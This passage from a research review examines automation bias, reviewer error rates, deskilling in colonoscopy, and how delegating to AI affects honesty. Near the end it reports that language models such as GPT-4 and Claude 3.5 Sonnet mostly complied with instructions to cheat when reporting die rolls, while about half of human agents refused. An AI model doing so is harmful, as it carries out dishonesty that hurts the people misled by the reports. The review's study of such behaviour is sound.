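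People defer to human experts as well as to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Wrong advice has also misled physicians who had taken a course in using AI.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured the effect more strictly, by counting correct judgements that people abandoned. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The experts' estimates improved overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing its wrong estimate. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates between 6 and 11 per cent.

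People who make numerical estimates can also defer in part. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates 40 per cent, sees an AI prediction of 60 and settles on 50, she has given the advice a weight of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted). People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI prediction influenced experts' final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. Its influence grew when the experts had little time. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did so under pressure, their final answers were further from the truth.

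Moving one's estimate halfway towards an algorithm's advice is sensible if the advice is as good as one's own judgement. But it makes errors harder to trace, because a reviewer who only shifted towards a wrong number never accepted it in a way an auditor could identify.

### Puzzles, chatbots and saying "I don't know"

Chatbots answer in fluent sentences, usually with a reason. To see how people treat such answers, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in all. They used puzzles that tempt people into a quick mistake. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and give the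 tempting wrong answer to others.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the assistant solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. People with the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed correct advice 93 per cent of the time and wrong advice 80 per cent. Access also raised their average confidence from about 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

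The 80 per cent figure overstates the harm, because the wrong answer was the one people are tempted to give anyway, so many participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure. These averages also imply that an assistant would raise people's overall accuracy if it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time, assuming they used it in the same way. Most current systems would easily exceed that on puzzles like these. The researchers accept that deferring can be reasonable, and Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) gives the example of structured tasks on which AI is more accurate than people.

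In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without help, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Among people who used the assistant regularly, accuracy under time pressure was 71.3 per cent when the assistant was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. But once they had asked for advice, people with a time limit were no more likely to accept wrong answers than people without one. A hurried caseworker may therefore gain more from a good system than a colleague with plenty of time, but may also have little chance of recovering from its mistakes.

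In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents for a correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, reports that the share of wrong advice they rejected rose from 20 to 42 per cent, although they still accepted more than half of it. Because they were offered money and feedback together, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

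A person who doubts the machine may not know the right answer either, and the best response is to leave the question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still do this when a machine offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

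In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions, while people who could ask AI for advice declined 3 per cent. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100. It made little difference whether people asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unprompted.

Some experiments paid participants 10 cents for a correct answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one. With these stakes, answering earns money on average for anyone who is more than 50 per cent likely to be correct, so people who were 75 per cent confident were right to answer, given what they believed. Their mistake was believing the AI's advice. Stakes made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately. When the researchers repeated the stakes before every question, people with access to AI declined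 8 per cent of questions, up from 2 per cent, while people without it declined 41 per cent.

The finding matters for benefits offices, even though mistakes about film trivia have much lower stakes. A caseworker who doesn't know whether a claim is valid can ask for more evidence. If a recommendation to refuse makes her feel that she already knows enough, she may never ask the claimant about a late report or a shared address.

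### Approving an agent's work

AI agents give the reviewer more to check, because she has to judge a series of actions or a finished product instead of a single answer. Many agents ask their users to approve risky steps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that had access to users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent had acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases the user couldn't tell from the request what would happen. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

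*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combined interviews with a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely practitioners watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or busy they are. They also care whether they can undo an action. Watching riskier tasks more closely is sensible, but it works only if people can see the risk.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether 36 people who could program in Python would notice a coding agent's mistakes. Each used the agent for six short tasks. Its code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where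 they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness doesn't explain this very well. The trouble was what they checked. In one task the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the mistake, since the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its work might not. Participants examined a risk related to the task's requirements in 40 cases and produced evidence of the defect in 35, but in five of those they didn't realise what the evidence meant.

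Programming knowledge helped. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. Experience of using agents made no measurable difference. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, so the difference could be partly luck, but it fits what Parasuraman and Manzey would predict. If the pattern holds more generally, rare errors will be especially hard to catch, because each will follow a long run of good work.

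The tasks were short and the participants had no stake in the software. A professional who has to maintain the code might check it more carefully. But most real projects are much larger, and agents now do work that would take a skilled person a day or more, which a reviewer can't check in ten minutes.

### When people do catch the errors

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) count nine studies that found automation bias and four that found little or none. Many of the nine used online workers who earn money by finishing tasks quickly and had no stake in the question, such as whether a stranger would reoffend. Others gave experts a task that wasn't part of their job. The bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work, as they did in all four studies that found little or no bias. Dratsch's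 radiologists are an obvious exception, and the count is rough because the groups described in the survey add up to more than nine. Still, it is reasonable to expect less deference from people who know the work and care about the result than from strangers paid by the task.

The best example comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which Ben Green cites as an exception to his pessimism. Child-welfare staff there answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate, with the help of a tool that shows a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova published a comparison of the scores staff saw with those the tool should have shown. Staff had changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow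 a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Unlike the participants in most experiments, the staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had their own grounds for thinking that a score was too high or too low. A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the tool should have calculated, so the findings don't show that staff could tell which children would come to harm. Still, they are evidence from real decisions that reviewers don't always defer to the tool.

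A large Chinese trial is also mildly reassuring. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot. The chatbot took a history and sent the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the clinical notes on these patients from the notes on other patients, which suggests that the 111 specialists did not copy the reports. They did use them, and their consultations were 29 per cent shorter.

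This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show that the specialists would have caught a mistake. The researchers didn't plant any errors, and the specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report. When the report and the doctor's notes covered the same point, they mostly agreed, as one would expect if the chatbot was usually right.

Officials may also follow advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023, using imagined decisions about teachers' jobs. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. But in the second experiment, with 904 people, they followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a teacher's ethnic group. This pattern, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, didn't appear in the third experiment, conducted with 1,345 civil servants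 shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but a single experiment can't show whether the scandal made the difference or civil servants had always behaved differently.

Selective adherence would be easy to miss, because an office's total override rate could look acceptable even if its caseworkers overrode bad advice for some claimants and not others.

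Other errors don't show up in any individual case. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge how a model performs across a hospital. A single false alert doesn't show how often the model is wrong, and clinicians get no alert for the cases it misses.

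### When review adds more errors than it removes

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and overrule a machine that was right. Whether review helps depends on three numbers: the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *e*; the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, *c*; and the share of correct outputs that she spoils by changing them, *f*. After review, the error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*,

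which is lower than *e* only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose a caseworker reviews 1,000 files, corrects 20 per cent of the machine's errors and wrongly overturns 1 per cent of its correct decisions. These figures are invented, but 20 per cent is close to the share of wrong advice that people rejected in Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

| Files out of 1,000 | Machine wrong 5% of the time | Machine wrong 1% of the time |
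|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 10 |
| Errors she fixes | 10 | 2 |
| Correct decisions she spoils | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Errors after review | 49.5 | 17.9 |

Her review makes almost no difference with the worse machine but nearly doubles the number of errors with the better one, although she is equally skilled and careful with both. Her review breaks even at *e* = *f* / (*c* + *f*), or about 4.8 per cent here. It would help with the better machine only if she spoiled no more than about 2 correct decisions in 1,000 or caught nearly all of the errors.

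*c* and *f* probably change as the machine improves. If long runs of correct output make people less attentive, the reviewer will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. She may also overrule the machine less often and so spoil fewer good decisions. In the extreme case she accepts everything, and both numbers are zero. Her review then has no effect on accuracy, but the office still pays her salary and can say that a human checked every file.

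In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. An AI system labelled each example, and the researchers arranged for 80 per cent of its labels to be right, so anyone who accepted every label would have scored 80 per cent. When the labels came without explanations, the tutors scored 70 per cent and the online participants 74 per cent.

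The published averages imply that the tutors answered correctly on about 34 per cent of the examples the AI got wrong, and incorrectly on about 21 per cent of those it got right. In 1,000 examples, they would have fixed 68 errors and introduced about 165. The online participants fixed fewer errors but also introduced fewer, so they did slightly better overall. Professional confidence lowered the tutors' accuracy here. In Allegheny County, staff knew facts that were missing from the score, whereas the tutors were reading the same short text as the AI system.

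The inequality compares a machine with human review to the same machine alone. It treats all errors as equally bad, but a benefits office might not. If the errors a caseworker fixes would have left honest people without food, and most of those she introduces are small overpayments, review could be worthwhile even when it adds errors overall. With the better machine in the table, each correction would have to matter about five times as much as each new mistake. Review could also be worthwhile for Susienka's reason, that a person should face what a decision does to somebody, but then the office should give the caseworker time to do that and not claim that she makes the decisions more accurate.

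The override rate on Wagner's list doesn't give *c* or *f*. To find them, somebody has to recheck a random sample of files without seeing what the machine or the reviewer decided. The sample has to include files on which the two agreed, because otherwise it will leave out every error they both made.

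## Does reliance wear away skill and the sense of responsibility?

A caseworker who has used a risk score for two years may have become worse at judging claims without it. Or she may judge as well as ever but feel that the system is responsible when she refuses a claim. She may also do things through the software that she would refuse to do by hand, such as stopping the benefits of someone she believes to be honest. Each of these changes can happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence. Most evidence about lost skill comes from medicine, where researchers can count what doctors find. The evidence about responsibility and conduct comes mainly from short experiments with volunteers.

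### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Software can draw a box around suspicious growths on the screen, and a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that the software raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points.

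In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors perform without AI after they have started using it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others, so their doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from about three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

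Detection fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

Since nobody randomised the two periods, anything else that changed between the autumn and the winter could explain the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. From the raw figures, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27 per cent. They fell by 31 per cent after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and alarming symptoms, so these differences don't explain the drop. But the researchers couldn't adjust for the reason for the examination in the 37 per cent of patients for whom it was unknown.

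Workload is a more serious problem. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, points out that the doctors performed about twice as many colonoscopies after the software arrived, and may have paid less attention to each one. Doctors look for growths mainly while they withdraw the camera. The study did not report how long withdrawal took (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*), so nobody can check whether the doctors were hurrying.

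Detection was also low on the days when the software was on. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives the rate as 25.3 per cent (186 of 734), which is lower than at the same centres before they had any software. Perhaps the workload or the patients lowered detection on all days that winter. Yuichi Mori, the senior author, also suggests that doctors in earlier trials may already have become worse at unaided examinations, which would have made the software look more useful than it was. The Polish figures don't fit this very well. If exposure to the software had badly damaged unaided work, there should have been a large gap between days with and without it, but the gap was only 2.9 points. The numbers are too small to settle the matter, though.

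The drop was also surprisingly fast for a loss of skill. The doctors had decades of experience and still practised without AI on many days, yet their detection rate fell by a fifth within months. A change in attention seems more likely, like the complacency that psychologists found in cockpits. In the correspondence that followed, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cited an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI assistance.

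Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the Polish study, preferred the term "skill reallocation". They argued that doctors practise less of whatever the tool does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the job, and that this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities needed when the tool fails. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the Polish study doesn't demonstrate it, because it found no improvement elsewhere to offset the loss. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, for instance, was practically the same in both periods. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to the letters that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for proper trials.

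### Two studies that found no loss

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at one Japanese centre that had installed detection software in half of its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They also kept a running score of each group of doctors' successes and failures, in which a change in slope would indicate a lasting improvement or decline. In the rooms without software, doctors with an initial detection rate of at least 25 per cent improved over time, while those with lower rates showed no significant change.

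An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called this reassuring but noted that the study included no beginners and that developers of the software were among the researchers. The study also lacked a comparison group of doctors who had never used the software, so the strong detectors may have improved for some other reason, and they might have improved more without the software.

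In February 2026, Henry and East raised a different worry about the same data in a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. Doctors had found invasive cancer more often without the software, at a reported rate of 1.8 per cent, than with it, at 0.7 per cent. Henry and East suggested that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the difference was only 31 cancers against 16, and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so software designed to reveal small growths was unlikely to have made a difference. They thought the two groups of patients had probably differed in some unmeasured way.

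The percentages seem to exaggerate the gap. Each group had 2,356 patients, so 31 cancers would be 1.3 per cent, not the published 1.8. The published figures agree only if the total for the group without software was about 1,700, so the percentages are probably shares of the growths that doctors found. Software that helps doctors find more small growths lowers that share even if it causes no cancers to be missed. The counts of high-grade adenomas, the most abnormal kind, were nearly equal, at 79 without the software and 72 with it. The difference in cancers remains and deserves a larger study, but it concerns what doctors see while the software is running, so it doesn't show deskilling, which is a decline in what they can do without it.

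The most direct test so far is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it and after they stopped. It measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

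| Study | Doctors | What the researchers compared | Detection without software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced, four Polish centres | Three months before and after its arrival | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53, one Japanese centre | Trends over three years | Rose for strong detectors, no clear change for weak ones |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced, three Norwegian clinics | Before using it and after giving it up | 28.3% and 27.2% (experienced); 31.9% and 36.3% (less experienced) |

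After adjustment, neither Norwegian group showed a change distinguishable from chance. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of detection to a 12 per cent rise. That range excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31 per cent, but the Polish estimate is also uncertain, with a range of 11 to 47 per cent.

Both studies could be right. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, and any polyps the Polish doctors missed were probably small, since they found as many advanced adenomas as before. The Norwegian study also had no control group and every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, especially among the seven less experienced doctors. Three of those seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

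A month later, Lenharo (2026) reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that deskilling appeared to be starting in medicine and other fields, and that 77 per cent of physicians in an American survey feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. For colonoscopy, at least, the evidence is too inconsistent to say that deskilling has started.

### A study that could decide between them

A better study would randomly assign hospitals to use the software or not, and then have doctors in both groups examine patients without it. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the unaided detection rates before and after in the hospitals that got the software, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the rates in the others, the effect of exposure is

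(*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁).

Subtracting the change in the control hospitals removes the effects of season and any general trend, which the Polish researchers could not separate from the effect of the software. If enough hospitals took part, random assignment would also make it unlikely that workload or the mix of patients changed more in one group than the other.

Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration have already run most of a study that could measure deskilling. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (2026) reports that they randomly chose 42 facilities to receive detection software and compared them with 97 others, using more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent where the software was available and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent elsewhere, a benefit of 4.9 percentage points when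 the second change is subtracted from the first. The study could have measured deskilling if the 42 facilities had also switched the software off on randomly chosen days. The agency has since decided to buy the software for all its facilities, so it will no longer have a control group. Jason Dominitz, the study's first author, regards deskilling as an open question.

The trial would need roughly 820 unaided examinations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, and about 3,400 to detect a fall half as large. It would in fact need more, because examinations by the same doctor tend to resemble each other and the rates before the change are uncertain. The researchers should also record how long doctors spend looking, and keep measuring detection for some months after removing the software. If detection recovered within days, the doctors had probably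 just stopped paying attention. A slow recovery, or none, would suggest that they had lost a skill.

Rosenbluth quotes the physician Robert Wachter, who asks whether such a loss would matter, given that doctors have lost other skills to new technology without harm. Another physician, Omer Ahmad, thinks AI is different, because algorithms can get worse as the world changes and need people to supervise them over the long term. If Vallor is right about supervisors, those people will need the skill.

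### Giving up sooner

Chatbots could also affect skill by making people less willing to work at a problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments in which some participants solved problems with access to GPT-5 and others solved the same problems without it. They then took the AI away without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

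| Experiment | People analysed | Final problems solved (after AI / never had AI) | Final problems skipped (after AI / never had AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying. The exclusions, including a few for inattention, removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the group with it, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap in correct answers was 6 points, down from 17 in the first. The difference in skipping in the second experiment could have been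 due to chance, though it was clear again in the reading experiment.

In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with AI reported using it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent among people who had asked for hints or clarification and 89 per cent among those who had the AI but didn't use it. People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the higher score among those who asked for hints may not be due to the hints. Those who didn't use the AI did better than the group that never had it, which suggests that they were more able or more motivated to begin with.

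The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget fractions. The simplest explanation for the lower scores is that one group had just practised a dozen problems and many people in the other had not. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the skipping. Instant answers may make ordinary effort feel slower than it used to, and people who never struggle may not find out what they can do. Both are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them. Participants who lost nothing by skipping may have done so because they were annoyed that their help had disappeared. The results also don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with regular use.

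A trainee caseworker has more reason to persist, because a claimant depends on her. But if she lets a system answer all the awkward cases in her first year, she misses the practice that Vallor argues moral skill depends on, and she may learn to expect such cases to take no effort.

### What researchers know about moral skill

None of this research measured moral judgement. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* gathered 937 papers, 584 of them empirical, but only 21 of the empirical papers dealt with AI. Those 21 relied heavily on self-reports, which are poor evidence of deskilling because someone who has stopped noticing hardship is unlikely to report it. The review describes it as a hypothesis that AI erodes higher-order thinking. It also searched only for harms and did not assess the quality of individual studies, so it can't show whether harms outweigh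 benefits.

Researchers have done more work on whether machines influence moral opinions. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some people answered alone. Others first heard the opinion of a supposed AI system, which was really a set of recordings played by a researcher. Some of these participants heard only an answer, and others also heard a sentence or two of justification. Another group joined a video call in which six actors posing as participants all gave the same answer. In 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the supposed AI chose options that most people reject.

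The AI's answers without reasons had the least influence. With reasons, they influenced people about as much as the unanimous actors did. But in the group with actors, 56 per cent of people's spoken answers differed from the ones they wrote privately, compared with less than 3 per cent in the AI groups. Many people apparently went along with the actors in public without agreeing, whereas those who sided with the AI seem to have agreed with it.

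The experiment had only about 40 people in each group, and the paper doesn't fully explain how it calculated its index of conformity. The actors gave answers without reasons, so the experiment can't show whether a human who offered the same justifications as the AI would have been just as persuasive. More importantly, being persuaded is different from losing a skill. Someone who tests a new argument before changing her mind is using moral judgement, but the experiment would have counted her as conforming, just like someone who accepted a fluent argument without testing it. The experiment also didn't test how participants handled new dilemmas afterwards without the AI.

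Some participants who had heard the AI's reasons said in interviews that the final decisions felt like their own. A caseworker persuaded by such reasons might likewise feel fully responsible for a refusal without realising how much the AI's recommendation had shaped her judgement.

### Feeling less responsible

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied the opposite case, in which people can see that a machine is limiting what they do. They asked 274 people to watch videos from a delivery drone that got into trouble ten times. Each time, six possible actions appeared, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it labelled as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. The last flight ended in a crash whichever action people picked. Participants then rated how responsible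 they felt.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who all felt about equally responsible. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were similar in all groups, so people who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible. Participants also chose the right action more often when only one was left. Removing two or four of the six options brought no detectable improvement, so in this experiment safety improved only when people no longer had a real choice.

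The people with one option were arguably right to feel less responsible. They could reject the action, but under 2 per cent of decisions in the experiment were rejections, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. Under List and Pettit's conditions, someone without control isn't a fair target for blame, and an employer who wanted her to feel responsible anyway would be asking her to be a moral crumple zone. The other groups' response is more worrying, because they felt responsible after a crash that none of their options could have prevented. An office could exploit this by giving caseworkers two buttons, neither of which helps the claimant. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

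The participants were volunteers who watched a simulation and answered the questions once, shortly after a crash. The study therefore shows how a restriction affects people's feelings at the time. To learn whether years of approving recommendations weaken a professional's sense of responsibility, researchers would have to follow the same people at work.

### Behaving worse through a machine

How responsible people feel also does not always match how well they behave, so conduct needs separate evidence. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, provides the strongest evidence, from 13 experiments. In the basic task, people privately see ten rolls of a die and earn one cent for each point they report. An honest person earns 35 cents on average, and someone who always reports a six earns 60.

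In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a machine that they had instructed in one of three ways. In the second, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The two studies had very similar results.

| Who reported the rolls | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A machine, following the participant's rule for each number | About 75% |
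| A machine trained on example data that the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine whose dial the participant set between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had expected vague instructions to encourage cheating, because people can then profit from a lie without spelling it out. Someone who writes a rule has to state that a two should be reported as a six, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. Honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

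People were probably more honest than the 15 per cent figure suggests. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so people who picked a setting at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. But Köbis and colleagues' main findings held when they analysed the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

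These results don't show that delegation made anyone a worse person. Köbis and colleagues assigned people to the methods at random, so the groups were presumably about equally honest beforehand, and they behaved differently because some methods made people feel less bad about cheating. The same people might have been honest if asked to report the next roll themselves. The experiment that Humanising Machine Intelligence proposed would help to show whether the habit carries over to other situations.

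Economists have also modelled how delegation could change the character of a population without changing any individual. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026), people can choose an AI agent that can only cooperate. Such agents help cooperative people trust each other, but selfish people can exploit them and so earn more. The model assumes that types who earn more become more common, so the share of cooperative people shrinks until nobody chooses the cooperative agent. This decline need not happen in a version where people can refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unrestricted agent. The model is not based on data, so it shows only that such a process is possible.

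Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. By the writers' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. When the instructions called for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, although they would have earned more by complying, whereas the language models overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions written for the particular task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often.

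The manager who sets a target in a benefits office rarely applies it to claimants. A manager who would never write a rule to accuse honest people might still tell a model to maximise the money it recovers. Some clerks may object if they have to send the resulting letters, as Colleen Taylor did over Robodebt. When software sends them, nobody at that stage can refuse, even if the remaining staff are as skilled and conscientious as before.

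## Do training, incentives and design keep people attentive?

An office that wants its caseworkers to catch more of a machine's errors can train them, reward them or change what appears on their screens. Each approach could have any of three effects. Caseworkers may follow the machine's advice less often, whether it is right or wrong. They may get better at telling good advice from bad, or at judging claims without any advice.

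Suppose, using invented figures, that software recommends either paying or refusing each claim and is right 90 per cent of the time. A caseworker accepts 90 per cent of its correct recommendations and 80 per cent of its wrong ones, so 83 per cent of her decisions are right. If a training course makes her more suspicious of every recommendation, so that she accepts 80 per cent of the correct ones and 70 per cent of the wrong ones, only 75 per cent of her decisions will be right. If the course instead teaches her to recognise bad recommendations, so that she still accepts 90 per cent of the correct ones but only 50 per cent of the wrong ones, 86 per cent will be right.

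Her override rate goes up either way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds the same weakness in two common research measures: how often people agree with an AI system and how often they switch to its answer. Lowering trust is a poor goal for similar reasons. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

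### Physicians with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically, which is far more training than most offices would provide. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references. About 70 per cent of the physicians in each trial group consulted ChatGPT's recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

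The researchers gave half of the physicians error-free recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Average accuracy was 84.9 per cent in the error-free group and 73.3 per cent in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 per cent in the other group.

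These averages include the three cases without errors. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the unadjusted gap in those cases was about 23 points.

Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that training doesn't remove the bias, but it can't show whether training reduces it. To test that, researchers would have to train only half of the participants and give flawed advice to half of each group. The size of the bias is also uncertain. The comparison group received good advice, which presumably helped, so some of the gap may come from lacking that help rather than from deferring to errors.

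### Teaching people how the machine works

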